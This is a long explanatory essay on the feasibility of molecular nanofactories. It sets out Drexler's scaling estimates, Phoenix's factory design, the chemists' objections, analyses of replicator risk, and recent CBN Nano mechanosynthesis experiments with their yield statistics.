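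A large product will still contain errors. Building a kilogram of carbon takes about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so an error rate of one in a trillion, which Drexler gave in a popular account from 1991, would leave some 25 trillion errors. That is far more than the "just a few atoms out of place" he said large products could have. The errors would still be a tiny fraction of the whole, and most would do no harm in a solid block. Some would matter in a computer or a motor, so the factory has to find and discard faulty parts or include spares.

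The calculation covers only failures in which the tool goes to the wrong place. A tool can also reach the right place and fail to react, or react in the wrong way, and most of the chemists' objections concern these failures. Drexler's margins against thermal vibration are wide enough that vibration is unlikely to stop a nanofactory from working. But the Canadian team's yields of 84 to 97 percent mean 3 to 16 failures per 100 attempts, far more than one error in 100 million.

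### Why the factory needs trillions of machines

A single arm, however accurate, would be too slow to make anything large. One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. An arm that places two atoms at a time, a million times a second, would need 2.5 × 10^16 seconds, or roughly 800 million years, to place them all.

Making the gram in an hour takes about 7 × 10^12 devices working together. If each filled a cube 100 nanometres wide, the size of Drexler's minimal assembler, they would all fit into seven cubic millimetres. Making a kilogram an hour would take a thousand times as many, or about seven millilitres of machinery, not counting the equipment that feeds, cools and controls it.

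Even a laboratory that could build one device every second would need more than 200,000 years to make seven trillion. If the devices could build more devices, however, a single one would grow to more than seven trillion in 43 doublings. At an hour per doubling, this would take less than two days.

For the same reason, a factory has to be able to make all of its own parts. Freitas and Merkle attach this condition, which is hard to meet, to Drexler's one-hour copying time. Hall compared two ways of meeting it. A simple system is little more than an arm that follows broadcast instructions, and it has to make everything slowly, one operation at a time. A complex system has about a hundred mills, each an assembly line for one kind of part, such as gears, shafts, bearings or pipes, and a few arms that put the parts together. It is more productive once it runs, but far more has to be built before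 it can make its first copy.

### Phoenix's tabletop factory

Drexler described his factory's layout only in general terms. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003), Chris Phoenix set out to specify the layout, control and cooling in enough detail to check whether such a factory could copy itself. He assumed that someone had already built the machine that does the chemistry, a programmable fabricator about 200 nanometres wide that can make things as complicated as itself, and asked how much more work it would take to build a useful factory.

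He rejected mills for this first version because nobody had worked out how many different stations a factory would need to make all its own parts, and because changing the design of one part might mean rebuilding the mill. General-purpose fabricators are slower and waste more energy, but the engineers need to design only one kind.

In each production cycle, every fabricator makes one block of its own size. A 200-nanometre block can hold a simple processor comparable to Intel's 8086, a chip from the late 1970s. Small cranes join eight blocks into one twice as wide, and after 19 doublings the result is a cube 10.5 centimetres across. The fabricators take minutes or hours to make each block and deliver only one per cycle, so each stage needs eight inputs rather than the four Merkle used. In the smallest stages, Phoenix added a ninth as a spare.

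The spares are needed because natural radiation will destroy some fabricators. He grouped the fabricators into modules, each controlled by one tiny computer, with 6,561 fabricators on each of two faces, of which only 4,096 have to work. If one fails, the computer switches to another without involving anything outside the module. Rintamaki raises the related concern about Drexler's design that some faults in a large system may develop slowly and stay hidden, and redundancy helps only if the factory detects that a part has failed.

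Phoenix designed the blocks to join through ridges on their faces that spread and interlock as they meet. He chose this because nobody had demonstrated that bare diamond surfaces bond seamlessly when pressed together, as they should in theory. He calculated that the joints would be 47 to 68 percent as strong as solid diamond, depending on the size of the ridges. The joints would need no glue or outside force and would tolerate some misalignment.

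With these choices, Phoenix estimated that a tabletop factory weighing 10 kilograms or less could make 4 kilograms of diamondoid in 3 hours and a copy of itself in as little as 15 hours. To fill a solid block in 3 hours, a fabricator has to place about 130,000 atoms a second, which is well below Drexler's rate. The factory would use much more power than Drexler's. Phoenix allowed each module 8 billionths of a watt, and a factory of this size has about 18 trillion modules, which comes to around 140 kilowatts. He acknowledged that primitive fabricators might use a lot of power, and planned to cool the factory with Drexler's ice-filled fluid.

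The factory contains about 1.4 × 10^17 working fabricators, which is 57 doublings from the first one. At 15 hours each, the doublings would take about five weeks if every version worked at the first attempt. This is roughly the basis for the view, which Freitas disputed, that a nanofactory could follow the first assembler within weeks or months. Phoenix himself wrote that nobody could estimate the real time with any certainty, because engineers would have to debug and redesign each larger version.

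### Copying without free-roaming replicators

None of this growth requires a machine that can survive on its own. In the abstract of their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, Phoenix and Drexler write that such systems need no ability to move about, use natural resources or undergo gradual mutation. The abstract appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*.

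A fabricator in Phoenix's design can't copy itself outside the factory. It gets purified chemicals through a pipe, power from a motor and instructions from an external computer, and it stops working if any of these is cut off. The whole factory can make another factory when its owner loads the right file, much as a machine shop can make the parts for another machine shop.

In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) also called systems without self-replicating machines simpler and more efficient. A free-roaming replicator has to carry equipment for finding raw materials, processing them and storing its own instructions, which takes up room that a factory could use for production.

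The argument is a convincing reason not to fear that a nanofactory would accidentally turn into grey goo. It is much less reassuring about deliberate misuse because, as Drexler has acknowledged, a factory that makes a wide range of products could make dangerous ones. It changes forecasts of rapid growth very little, provided that people or AI systems keep supplying the factories with chemicals, energy and space.

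### The missing first machine

All of these designs need a machine that would be hard to make without a similar machine. Phoenix assumed that the first fabricator already existed, and Drexler's one-hour copying time starts with a finished factory. Neither calculation estimates how long it would take to build the first one.

The last part of *Nanosystems* has two chapters on how such a factory could be developed, in which Drexler reasons backwards from the full factory. Before it would come a minimal assembler, working with diamondoid in a sealed space. Before that would come softer machines working in a liquid, and before those, molecules that assemble themselves or that a microscope tip puts in place. He also discusses what would determine the development time, but he describes these steps in far less detail than the factory itself.

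The largest gap is between the soft machines and the hard ones. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Richard Jones called it "a huge gap in the implementation pathway" and noted that even supporters disagree about how to cross it.

Drexler described the same gap in his conversation with Open Philanthropy. He said that hard machines are easy to design but nobody can make them yet, while soft machines are hard to design but fairly easy to make, because chemists can already produce the molecules and let them assemble themselves. He had written little about how to get from soft machines to hard ones. He suggested keeping the liquid for as long as possible, since it carries molecules to where they are needed and turns them in every direction without machinery, and mechanizing these functions one at a time.

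## Objections from chemists and physicists, and the replies

Drexler's critics in chemistry worried more about unwanted reactions than about placing molecules accurately. Some physicists also doubted that rigid, molecule-sized machines would run well, or that anyone had described them in enough detail to find out.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he wrote that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive.

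Smalley pictured a robot arm that picks up one atom and inserts it among others. A chemical bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so the robot would have to control those atoms too, with another arm for each. He thought an ordinary reaction involves five to 15 atoms in a space about a nanometre wide, and that the fingers of so many arms would never fit there. A cubic nanometre of diamond contains about 176 atoms, so 15 fingers of only a dozen atoms each would fill it. Smalley called this lack of room the fat fingers problem. He also expected an atom to bond to the finger holding it and often fail to come off in the right spot, which he called the sticky fingers problem.

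Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Freitas and Merkle added that many reactions need only two reactants. One can sit on a surface while a single tip brings the other, as the researchers Ho and Lee had already done with a scanning probe. If that still left too little room, chemists could make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by conventional methods, and the machine would only have to join them. The ribosome similarly builds proteins from ready-made amino acids.

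Stickiness needs a more careful answer because a tool must bond to whatever it carries. One of Drexler's proposed tools holds a carbon atom by a double bond. The atom inserts itself into a strained bond on the workpiece without an energy barrier. The arm then twists 90 degrees to break the weaker half of the double bond and pulls to break the other half.

This works if the workpiece holds the carbon more strongly than the tool does. Call the difference in energy E. If the tool withdraws slowly enough for the carbon to settle on the side that binds it better, the chance that it stays on the tool is roughly

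exp(−E / kT)

At room temperature, keeping failures to one in 100 million requires an E of about 7.6 × 10^-20 joules, or an eighth of the energy of a single carbon-carbon bond. Keeping them to one in 10^15 requires about a quarter of that bond energy. Many pairs of tool and surface should meet that condition and many will not, so stickiness limits the choice of tools without ruling them all out. The Canadian team's high yields when placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon would be hard to explain if Smalley's two problems were as fundamental as he claimed.

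### Chemistry without water

Smalley made a better argument two years later. In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduced four letters between the two men. In his first letter Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome can do precise chemistry. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Phoenix co-founded, treated this as a retreat in a statement that appears in Foresight Institute's *CRN published debate shows weakness of MNT denial*.

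Smalley evidently thought the concession did little to weaken his case. Enzymes work in water, he wrote, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and living things have never made a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. He argued that a machine that relied on enzymes could make only the same range of products, and that one without them would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries".

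Drexler answered that a nanofactory contains no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and other chemical groups fixed near the reaction site would do the job of a solvent or catalyst. The arm would also hold the two molecules in the best position while they vibrate against each other more than a trillion times a second, giving even an unlikely reaction many chances to happen. He pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond in solution or from hot gases.

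Drexler was right about water, but Smalley raised an objection in his last letter that does not depend on that issue. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. It takes 45 numbers to describe where 15 atoms are, three for each atom, while an arm that holds a molecule rigidly controls only six, three for its position and three for its orientation. Smalley thought that only something as elaborate as an enzyme could control the rest.

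An arm does not need to control all 45 numbers, because atoms settle into low-energy arrangements on their own. Chemists control none of these numbers in a flask and still get predictable products. Positioning also prevents many side reactions by keeping molecules away from sites where they might react in unwanted ways. Side reactions are still possible at the chosen site, and each must have a higher energy barrier than the intended reaction. By the same formula, a reaction that goes right 99 percent of the time needs a gap of 4.6 kT, and one with a single error in 100 million needs a gap four times as large. That accuracy is far beyond what most chemists ask of a reaction, although nothing rules it out.

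The question worth disputing was how many reactions reliably give the intended product. Drexler had written that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer should choose other conditions or another product. Smalley said he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable combinations of conditions and products would be anything but "a very, very short list". Neither man tried to draw up the list in these letters, which dealt mostly with fingers, enzymes and whether talk of danger or talk of impossibility would do more harm to the field.

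Freitas and Merkle make a fair point that one working design would show an assembler is feasible, while a proof of impossibility has to cover every possible design. Smalley's arguments fell far short of such a proof. But the lack of a proof is no guide to how long an assembler will take to build. In the same chapter, Freitas and Merkle suggested that the first assembler or nanofactory might arrive in 2015–2019. They based this estimate on toy machines that copy themselves. The first hand-operated blocks that did this date from 1957 and the first fully automatic machine from 2002, so Freitas and Merkle added those 45 years to the early 1970s, when someone first assembled a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas.

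### Whether anyone could test the proposals

In a correspondence with Phoenix around 2005, Philip Moriarty, the Nottingham physicist whose group later tried working with diamond and gave it up, questioned whether anyone had specified the reactions and the tool tips well enough for an experimenter to test them. In his own factory design, Phoenix took the machine that does the chemistry as given. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the rest of the factory would work, but it doesn't give an experimenter anything to test.

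The advocates accepted much of the criticism. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* is their own long list of unsolved problems, and it incorporates the concerns that Moriarty and Jones had put in writing. Its compilers call the list "almost certainly incomplete".

Researchers must work out how to build the tool tip with existing techniques, and then how to check its structure without destroying it. The microscope has to return the tip to the same site with an error of no more than 0.02 to 0.05 nanometres after a round trip of a thousand nanometres. According to the Collaboration, even a very small misalignment will form an unwanted bond, and a small change in the tool's tilt can make a reaction less reliable. Designers also have to list all the wrong structures that each reaction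 might produce, and the barrier to forming each one.

Stray gas is another difficulty, because a reactive tool will react with almost anything. In a good laboratory vacuum, about a billionth of a torr, an exposed tip lasts around 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule may ruin it, so an experimenter who needs several minutes for each operation gets only a few attempts. The Collaboration suggests working inside a tiny closed box of 10,000 cubic micrometres. At the same pressure, the box would contain on average about a third of one stray molecule, so the tip could last much longer, provided that the walls do not release gas.

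The list also includes a series of experiments. The first is to remove one hydrogen atom by mechanical force alone. The next three are to add one, to place a pair of carbon atoms, and to carry out two reactions in a row at the same site. The last three are to make a new structure with a repeatable sequence, then a solid three-dimensional object, and finally an object with curved, strained walls like those of a bearing. The 2026 Canadian result comes closest to the carbon-pair step, though it used silicon instead of diamond.

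Moriarty's objection was correct when he made it, and the advocates have since answered part of it. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle gave him 65 reaction sequences that were specific enough to try. His group then had trouble with imaging because of the diamond surface, a problem that no list of reactions would have fixed. A factory would also need reactions for every kind of part it contains, including its motors and tools. Open Philanthropy reports that Moriarty still expected molecular manufacturing to work only with a limited range of materials. Drexler might agree, since he also proposes a limited range.

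### Hard machines and soft ones

Richard Jones objected to applying the methods of mechanical engineering at the molecular scale. Kurzweil Library's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) summarises an article in which he argues that low Reynolds numbers, constant Brownian motion and strong surface forces will make Drexler's machines difficult to achieve.

The Reynolds number measures an object's momentum relative to the drag of the fluid around it. It is about a million for a human swimmer, and about one ten-thousandth for a device 100 nanometres wide moving through water at a millimetre a second. When such a device's motor stops, drag halts it in less than the width of an atom. Surrounding molecules also jostle the device, an effect called Brownian motion. Drag and Brownian motion matter a great deal for a medical robot in the bloodstream, and for the early machines that would work in a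 liquid. They matter much less for a mill in a vacuum, where there is no drag and Drexler's stiffness calculations already allow for the shaking.

Surface forces are just as strong in a vacuum. All solids attract each other at very short range, and small objects have a lot of surface for their weight. By the standard formula, two flat diamond faces 0.3 nanometres apart attract each other with a pressure of nearly 6,000 atmospheres. For a cube 100 nanometres wide, the pull is more than 100 billion times the cube's weight, so an arm that puts the cube in the wrong place will have trouble picking it up again.

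A designer can also use these forces. The Nanofactory Collaboration expects many assembled parts to stay together by this attraction alone. A part can also slide sideways without losing energy if the attraction stays the same all along its path. Physicists have measured extremely low friction between clean crystal surfaces whose atoms do not line up. Nobody knows whether whole mills and gearboxes would run as smoothly, which is a serious gap because the factory's design allows for little waste heat.

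Small parts may also not keep the shapes they were designed to have. An atom at the surface of a crystal lacks neighbours on one side and may bond to the atom beside it instead, which changes the surface. In a diamond cube two nanometres wide, about a quarter of the atoms are at the surface, so a small gear could end up with a different shape from its design. Designers plan to cap most of the spare bonds with hydrogen, but the surface is bare when the tool adds to it. Sapphire surfaces can change too, with the outermost oxygen atoms shifting by about half the spacing between layers.

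A part can last without being in its most stable form. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite but lasts because the energy barrier between the two is high. At room temperature, one site will hold its shape for about a year on average if its barrier is a third of the energy of a carbon-carbon bond. For a machine with 20 million such sites to go a year without a single change, each barrier has to be nearly half the bond energy. Many diamondoid parts probably meet this requirement. But the Collaboration concedes that simpler simulations, which treat bonds roughly like springs, "cannot accurately determine" which parts are stable, so checking them requires slower quantum calculations.

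Cells are subject to the same forces and use them. In an interview published by Open Philanthropy (2014), Jones said that two of the principles involved, self-assembly and Brownian motors, have hardly any parallel in mechanical engineering. Neither needs stiff arms or a vacuum. In self-assembly, parts move randomly through water until they meet the partners they fit. In a Brownian motor, heat shakes a part back and forth while a chemical reaction blocks the backward steps, so on average the part moves forward.

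Jones proposed that engineers could either take motors out of cells and build them into artificial structures or apply the cell's methods to synthetic materials. He also thought that making things should be a small part of the field, and that the more interesting machines would process energy and information or interact with living cells. Foresight Institute's *Debate with "Soft Machines" continues* contains the reply that people need better machines for making things before they can build those.

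Despite their dispute, Jones and Drexler both treat the cell as proof that molecular machinery can be powerful, and both told Open Philanthropy that soft materials are the better place to start, whereas Moriarty preferred to start with hard ones. Jones has a strong case that soft machines are easier to build first, but a weaker one that hard machines would not work, because the success of cells without stiff parts is little evidence about whether a factory with stiff parts would work.

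### Replicators loose in the environment

In 2023 the pseudonymous blogger bhauth argued that a free-living replicator made of diamondoid would do worse than bacteria in energy, materials and catalysis. Some simple estimates support this argument against grey goo and against the versions of Yudkowsky's scenario that end with diamondoid machines spreading through the open air.

Catalysis is probably the worst of the three. The exposed tip that lasts 1,000 seconds in a laboratory vacuum would last about a nanosecond in ordinary air, where the pressure is nearly a trillion times higher. Unlike bacteria, which do their chemistry in the water they live in, a replicator working outdoors would therefore have to carry a sealed chamber, with pumps or sorting wheels to let the right molecules in, and copy all of that each time it replicated.

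Materials are not much easier to obtain. Carbon is common, but in the air it is bound up in carbon dioxide, which makes up about one molecule in 2,400, and the replicator has to remove the oxygen before it can build anything. Some of the tool tips that Freitas and Merkle designed also contain germanium, which is rare.

In a 2000 paper on how fast runaway replicators could consume the living world, Freitas assumed that they would use about 100 million joules of energy for every kilogram they convert. Sunlight averages roughly 200 watts per square metre over day and night. If replicators completely covered a square metre and captured a fifth of that sunlight, they would gain about 35 grams a day. Good crops and algae can gain a few tens of grams a day over the same area. Replicators that were twice as efficient and needed a third of the energy per kilogram would grow six times as fast. That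 would be a real advantage, but they would still stop doubling once they had covered the sunlit surface.

Replicators that ate living things would not have to wait for sunlight, but Freitas found that their waste heat would limit how fast they could spread unnoticed. He calculated that if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Replicators that worked ten times as fast would give off heat ten times as fast, so people would notice them sooner. Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every scenario he examined early enough for a defence. This is optimistic, because it assumes that somebody has a defence ready. His figures do rule out the popular idea that replicators could consume the world over a weekend without anyone noticing the heat.

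Bhauth's objections have good answers. A replicator does not have to beat bacteria at everything to be dangerous. Bacteria have viruses and predators that evolved alongside them, and a new organism might have none, much as an imported weed can spread without being a better plant. A designer could also keep what works in cells, including the water and the enzymes, and improve only the parts that evolved poorly. These answers are convincing for engineered life, but they do little to support the case for diamondoid replicators, because the most dangerous replicator of this kind would probably resemble a modified bacterium.

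These objections don't apply to a factory in a sealed vacuum, which doesn't have to find its own materials or protect its tools from the weather. Someone who fully accepts bhauth's arguments can still expect nanofactories to double in number every few hours if their owners can supply them. A von Neumann probe is an intermediate case. On an asteroid it would already have a vacuum, but it would have to find, mine and purify everything else by itself.

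### What the independent reviews concluded

Outside reviewers have looked at the question several times, but never at much length. Britain's Royal Society dismissed the idea in a report, writing that it had "seen no evidence of the possibility" of such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. According to Open Philanthropy, only two pages of the report deal with the subject. Those pages cite the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, and seem to be about small mobile assemblers, not factories.

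The US National Research Council offered a somewhat better assessment in its 2006 review of the national nanotechnology programme, which gave four pages to atomically precise manufacturing. The committee did no experiments and identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations. It accepted that theorists can calculate how perfect and complex the products might be, but would not treat those results as predictions of how a real factory would perform.

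The committee also explained why so few people had checked Drexler's work. Scientists usually study what exists, and engineers usually design what they can build almost immediately. Drexler asked what future tools could make, which falls outside both jobs. Few qualified people had looked for errors, so the failure to find any is weaker evidence for his work than it may seem. The committee recommended funding experiments that connect with the theory, which was the right response to this kind of dispute.

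Open Philanthropy's 2015 review, which its staff called a "shallow investigation", surveyed opinion to find out whether the risks deserved a donor's attention. The staff talked to Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and Adam Marblestone, an MIT scientist who advised the organisation, and did not try to judge the technical arguments themselves. The five generally thought that some form of APM is plausible in principle, but this should not carry too much weight, because two of them were long-standing advocates and none was a synthetic chemist. None of them suggested that the Drexler–Smalley letters had settled whether APM is feasible.

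They disagreed about why progress had been slow. Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether APM is feasible and how to get there. Jones thought the science was simply hard, though he conceded that ambitious and uncertain projects struggle to get funding, and he estimated that about $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. Drexler and Phoenix thought that APM powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on a route. The other three expected it to take longer. More than a decade has passed without that investment or agreement, so Drexler and Phoenix's estimate remains untested.

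## What laboratories have built atom by atom

Experimenters have moved single atoms since 1990. A nanofactory would need a harder technique, in which a tool of known structure holds a reactive fragment, presses it against a chosen site and leaves it bonded there. In 2025 and 2026 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported doing this a few atoms at a time, on silicon cooled close to absolute zero.

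### The microscope and its early uses

Most of this work depends on the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface and applies a few volts between them. Electrons cross the gap by a quantum effect called tunnelling, and the current falls roughly tenfold for every extra tenth of a nanometre of distance. As the tip sweeps across the surface, a control circuit raises and lowers it to keep the current steady. The recorded heights form an image that shows single atoms.

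The tip can also change the surface. In 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used one to drag xenon atoms across nickel. Xenon barely sticks to metal, so they did not have to make or break any strong bonds. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025), the first of CBN's three main papers, reports that by 1995 researchers could knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface with electrons from the tip. It also describes how others learned to strip the iodine from small molecules lying on a metal, push the remaining pieces together and make them react.

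Researchers began using mechanical force a little later. In 2003 a group in Japan pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface, and put others back, by pressing gently with an atomic force microscope, which senses force instead of current. In 2008 researchers used a similar instrument to write small patterns by swapping single atoms between the tip and the surface. Both methods were mechanosynthesis, but nobody used them to build outwards from the surface. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues note in CBN's main paper on carbon, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), that most structures made with probe tips had stayed flat.

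### The problem of the unknown tip

Progress was slow partly because experimenters seldom knew what was on the end of their tip. They usually prepare a metal tip by touching it to the surface or applying a large voltage until it gives a sharp picture, and each contact rearranges its last few atoms. This hardly matters for taking pictures, but in a mechanical reaction the end of the tip is one of the two reactants, so experimenters who do not know what is there cannot expect the same product twice.

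CBN's solution, inverted-mode STM, swaps the roles of probe and sample. The moving probe is a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts the point and leaves a clean, flat silicon terrace tens of nanometres across. The fixed sample below is also silicon, with tall, narrow molecules scattered over it.

In any STM, the current flows where the probe and the sample are closest. When a flat terrace on the probe passes over a tall molecule on the sample, the closest point is the top of the molecule, so the molecule acts as the tip and the image shows the terrace. Each upright molecule on the sample produces a separate image of the same terrace.

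The researchers therefore know both reactants, because they can see the terrace atom by atom and chemists synthesised the molecule with a known structure. The same molecule can also react with the terrace, which is why the company calls it a molecular tool. After a reaction, the researchers move the probe sideways to an unused molecule and look at the result. If the terrace gets damaged, they can reheat the chip, and they can do this at least a dozen times.

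The main tool is built around adamantane, a small cage of carbon atoms arranged as they are in diamond, with a germanium atom in place of one of the carbons. Three flexible legs bond the tool to the silicon sample. A pair of carbon atoms points upwards from the germanium, capped by an iodine atom to keep the pair from reacting too early.

Not all of the tools land upright. When Barrera and colleagues examined a sample with an ordinary sharp tip, most of the features were too short to be upright tools. The flat probe filters these out, since a molecule lying on its side gives a poor picture or none. Even so, only some of the usable molecules give a good picture of a terrace coated with hydrogen, and the team does not yet know why.

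The difficulty of making usable tips seems to have been part of what held the field up. Before settling on the heated chip, the team tried to make flat silicon tips inside the microscope by pushing the tip into the sample, passing a large current and pulling away. A usable tip took from a few hours to a month, and the outcome was largely random. According to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by one of CBN's chemists, papers on this kind of mechanosynthesis stopped in 2011 and patent applications took their place. He says the company's first experimental paper, on a simpler germanium tool, partly identified where to start.

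That post also lists the design rules the team arrived at. A good tool is highly symmetrical, has a rigid body on loose legs, and forms strong bonds with the surface. Its legs must match the spacing of the surface atoms, and its reactive end must be stable and easy to reach. It seems a clever designer could work out all of these rules from theory. But the team found some other difficulties only at the microscope, such as molecules that give poor images for unknown reasons.

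### Removing one hydrogen atom

The first reaction the company reported was the removal of a single hydrogen atom. The researchers coated the terrace with hydrogen, which attaches to the unfilled bonds of the surface silicon and makes it unreactive. They then raised the voltage to about 4 volts to knock the iodine off a tool, leaving a carbon atom with an unfilled bond. A carbon atom in this state binds hydrogen much more strongly than silicon does, so it can pull a hydrogen atom off the surface.

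The researchers lined up the tool with one hydrogen atom, set the voltage to zero and moved the tool 200 picometres closer (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre). They pulled it back, took an image and tried again, going 50 picometres deeper each time. In their published example, the hydrogen moved to the tool at 350 picometres. The image then changed in height and sharpness, and a bright spot appeared where the hydrogen had been, an exposed site that chemists call a dangling bond.

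An energy barrier keeps the hydrogen on the silicon when the tool is further away. The barrier shrinks as the tool approaches and eventually disappears. Barrera and colleagues calculate that the hydrogen's energy is about 3 × 10^-19 joules lower on the tool than on the silicon. That is around four times the difference needed to keep failures to one in 100 million at room temperature, by the same formula used for Smalley's sticky fingers.

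The paper reports success in 27 of 28 trials, but its supplement shows that a trial counted as a success if it removed exactly one hydrogen atom, even the wrong one. The tool removed the intended atom in 20 trials and a different one in seven. In the remaining trial, the tool broke and hydrogen was stripped from a wide area. In a second series, which removed another hydrogen atom to make a pair of dangling bonds, all 24 attempts removed one atom and 21 removed the right one. The chance of making the intended pair this way was therefore about 63 percent.

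The misses are more likely to come from difficulty in aiming than from thermal vibration, which at 4.4 kelvin would move even a tool with a stiffness of only 1 newton per metre by less than 0.01 nanometres. Once a tool loses its iodine, it shows the rows of silicon atoms but not the individual atoms, so the researchers have to work out its position from earlier pictures while correcting for slow drift in the motors. Dangling bonds also sometimes hop to the neighbouring atom. Drexler's accuracy calculations cover how much a stiff arm shakes, and these experiments show that locating the arm can be a separate problem.

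### Placing a pair of carbon atoms

For the carbon experiments, Cowie and colleagues used a hydrogen-coated silicon terrace. Silicon atoms on this surface join in pairs, and the pairs line up in rows with troughs between them. The team prepared each site by using voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough. This left two dangling bonds facing each other, with hydrogen still covering almost everything around them.

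They then move the probe away from the prepared site before stripping the iodine from a tool, so that the loose iodine does not land where they want to build. They bring the tool under the middle of the pair, set the voltage to zero and switch off the circuit that normally controls the height. The probe moves in and out repeatedly, going 50 picometres deeper each time, less than half the length of the carbon pair. The researchers take a picture after each step and stop when a dark feature replaces the two bright dangling bonds in the tool's picture. Finally, they move to a fresh tool that still has its iodine and take a close-up.

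In the simulation that accompanies the experiment, the outer carbon atom first bonds to one of the two silicon atoms. As the probe retracts, it stretches the tool, the carbon pair and the silicon until the weakest bond breaks, the one between the carbon and the tool's germanium atom. The pair is left standing upright on one silicon atom, then tips over the trough and bonds to the other. The process needs no heat or electric current, because the probe's motion supplies the energy to get over every barrier.

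In the experiment, the carbon stays on the silicon more than nine times out of ten. A simpler calculation on small model molecules would have wrongly suggested that it leaves with the tool, because there the carbon's bond to germanium is about 1 percent stronger than its bond to silicon. That difference is too small for this kind of calculation to settle which bond would break, so the team needed the experiment to find out.

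The researchers also depend on calculation to know what they have made, because an STM picture shows where electrons flow easily, not which atoms are present. Cowie and colleagues identify the product by comparing the picture with a simulated one, ruling out known defects and other arrangements, and checking that the picture of the tool itself changed in the usual way. They also cite the making of the same structure from acetylene gas, which supports the identification but is reported only in an unpublished manuscript by people at the same company. Together, the arguments are fairly strong for the single pair of carbon atoms.

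The team repeated the procedure to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in the shape of an X. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

The researchers also pressed a second tool against a carbon pair they had already placed. The new pair bonded to the old one, making a chain of four carbon atoms that bridges the trough, a structure nobody had reported before. The evidence for its identity is a little weaker because the simulated image contains a feature that the real one lacks. The team attributes this difference to limited resolution. But the four-atom bridge is much lower in energy than any alternative arrangement they calculated.

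### Multiplying the yields

The longest sequence for which the team gives statistics has four steps. The first two steps place two carbon pairs side by side, and the last two extend each pair into a four-atom chain, so the finished pattern has eight carbon atoms.

| Structure after the step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
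| Two pairs side by side | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| One chain of four beside one pair | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Two chains of four side by side | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Each yield counts only attempts that began with the right starting structure, so the chance of getting through the whole sequence is the product of the four:

0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

About seven in ten sequences would finish without an error, assuming the steps are independent and not counting any failures in making the dangling bonds.

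The chance of completing a sequence without error falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. If each placement works with probability p, the chance that n placements all work is p^n. Nine placements at 93 percent, as in the X, would all succeed a little over half the time. A hundred would all succeed about once in a thousand runs. That last figure is very sensitive to the yield. If the true yield is at the top of the confidence interval, 96 percent, the odds are about one in 60, and if it is at the bottom, 89 percent, they are roughly one in 100,000.

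Inspection changes this arithmetic, because the researchers can see an error before they build on top of it. Suppose they can repair a fraction r of their failures. The chance of finishing n placements correctly is then

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

With a yield of 93 percent per placement and no repair, a hundred placements in a row almost never all succeed. If the researchers could repair nine in ten failures, all hundred would succeed about half the time. If they could repair 99 in a hundred failures, all hundred would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The repairs would add little work, since only about seven placements in a hundred would need them.

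Of the 351 attempts in the table, 24 failed, and it is unclear whether such failures can be repaired. In nine of them, the tool pulled off a hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon. Putting a hydrogen atom back might be a fairly easy fix, but the team has not shown that step. Another 11 left odd features that each appeared only once and that nobody could explain. Most of the remaining four produced the same misplaced carbon structure during the last step, and the researchers have two theories about how it forms. They have not reported removing a misplaced carbon pair and trying again.

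Drexler's minimal assembler would need an accuracy of one error in 100 million. To reach that from a 93 percent yield, the researchers would have to repair all but about one in seven million failures. A factory could instead throw away bad parts, as Phoenix's design does with faulty blocks. But one of his 200-nanometre blocks would take some 700 million placements if it were solid diamond. For half of these blocks to come out perfect, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion, though a higher rate would be acceptable if most errors did no harm.

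Inspection is also slow, because the microscope has to scan the site line by line after every change in depth. Drexler's factory would work far too fast to take a picture after every reaction, so it would have to rely on reactions that nearly always work, with occasional checks on finished parts.

### Bare silicon and a redesigned tool

The high yields depend heavily on the hydrogen coating. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, the company's third main paper, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom can react. The tool left its carbon pair on the surface in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. The carbon could land in any of three arrangements, so the yield of any particular one was lower. In many of the other 90 attempts, the tool pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

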